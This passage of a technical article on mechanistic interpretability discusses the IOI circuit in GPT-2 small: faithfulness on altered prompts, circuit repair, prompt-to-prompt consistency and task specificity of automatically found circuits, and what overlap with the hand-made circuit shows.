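The full model does worse on the altered prompts, but the isolated circuit does almost as well as before. Nainani and colleagues attribute this to the test itself. The published circuit includes the repetition-detecting heads only on the route through the second "John", because ordinary IOI sentences repeat no other name. The ablation therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, which is what makes the altered prompts difficult. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John", so the name movers avoid the wrong name more reliably than in the full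 model.

Here the ablation can raise the score above 100% by removing misleading information from the input to helpful heads. Unlike in the invented example, no harmful head needs to be involved.

The repair kept all 26 heads and added a small number of connections. Adding ten connections that process the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO prompts to 1.62, a faithfulness of 0.77. Adding ten more for the third "Mary" gave a faithfulness of about 0.79 on TripleIO prompts. The number of connections grew from 110 to 120 and then 130. Nainani and colleagues report a 100% overlap with the original circuit in heads, and overlaps of 92% and 85% in connections.

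The method partly guarantees those percentages, because the researchers started with the old circuit and added to it, so the new circuits contain every old connection. Repeating the path-patching search on the new prompts gives better evidence. The search again found the known name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no other head had a comparable direct effect on the answer. So GPT-2 small seems to use the same heads for these sentences, but with a wider set of inputs than the published circuit includes.

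The order of the names also matters. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues suspect that previous-token head 2.2 causes this gap, because it put an average of 0.57 of its attention on the first of the two names and about 0.26 on the second. They leave the details for later work.

### Consistency and specificity

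A circuit found by averaging over a thousand prompts may not accurately describe how the model processes any one of them, and it may describe how the model performs other tasks just as well as the one it was found for. Li and Subramani examine both possibilities. They credit Shi and colleagues (2024) with statistical tests of whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal, and add the requirements that it be consistent and specific.

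For each of their six tasks, they took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for every prompt, made up of the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the single-prompt circuits. Reuse is the share of a single-prompt circuit's components that are also in the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. If a prompt's circuit has 20 components and 18 are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 90%.

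To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and recorded the accuracy on 200 new prompts from every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. With six tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means that ablating the circuits for other tasks harms performance on $A$ about as much as ablating $A$'s own circuit. The researchers ran every test twice, once with heads and MLP layers as the units and once with single MLP neurons.

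| Unit | Search method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are stable from prompt to prompt but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but vary between prompts. The measured stability depends on the share of single-prompt circuits in which a component must appear to count as reused. Average reuse under EAP-IG falls to 60.8% when that share is 85%, and to 38.5% when it is 100%.

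IOI is an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its own circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged. Ablating its circuit of heads and MLP layers did clearly more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But when Li and Subramani split pairs of circuits into shared and separate parts, most of the damage came from the shared part, and the components that only the IOI circuit contained had little effect on IOI.

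These results concern larger models and may not apply to the hand-made circuit in GPT-2 small. MLP layers make up much of the automatically found circuits, including over 90% of those EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks are MLP layers. The other three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text. Ablating components like these harms almost any task. Li and Subramani replaced activations with zeros, which makes general damage more likely, but their conclusions also held when they used means. For the GPT-2 small circuit, Wang and colleagues left out the MLP layers, tested heads at particular positions, and used pABC prompts to filter out general language processing.

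Still, their heads may not be specific to IOI either. Li and Subramani cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that in the larger GPT-2 medium the IOI circuit shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. That overlap would make sense if the heads do general jobs, such as copying a word or detecting a repetition. Strict specificity may be the wrong standard for them, except when an experimenter wants to switch off one behaviour, because ablating shared heads would affect other behaviours too.

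### Overlap with the hand-made circuit

Many studies skip these tests and instead count how many of the 26 published heads a method finds. The count can show that a method is not picking heads at random. For example, EAP-IG's ten highest-ranked heads all belong to the published circuit. The chance of this happening with ten heads drawn at random from the model's 144 is less than one in a hundred million. Such a result also makes it likely that the method finds heads with a real function, because some of the evidence for the published heads comes from their weights and attention patterns.

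Low overlap is harder to interpret. The 13-head circuit contains only half of the published heads but has the smaller faithfulness gap. The two small compiled models on which ACDC did badly with corrupted values are a clearer case. Conmy and colleagues had scored ACDC there against the connections that matter when values are replaced with zeros. Miller and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing and the head importance score to work on connections, and scored all three methods against the connections that matter with corrupted values. All three then recovered the correct circuit perfectly, so the earlier low scores had come from the set of connections used as the correct answer and from the unit each method worked on.

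High overlap doesn't prove that a circuit is right, either. The circuit that scored 2.59 on TripleIO prompts included all 26 heads but was wrong because it lacked some of the connections between them. A list of heads also leaves out positions, so two circuits can have the same heads but move information between different tokens. If a method uses the same kind of corrupted prompt as the original search, both may miss the same heads.

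When a method finds a head that isn't on the published list, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb, an experimenter can test the head instead of counting it as an error. The experimenter first finds sets $K$ for which the published circuit has a high incompleteness score, then adds the head to the circuit. If this lowers the score for those sets on prompts not used in the search, the published list was probably incomplete. If the score doesn't change, the head may still do something that the corrupted prompts can't reveal.
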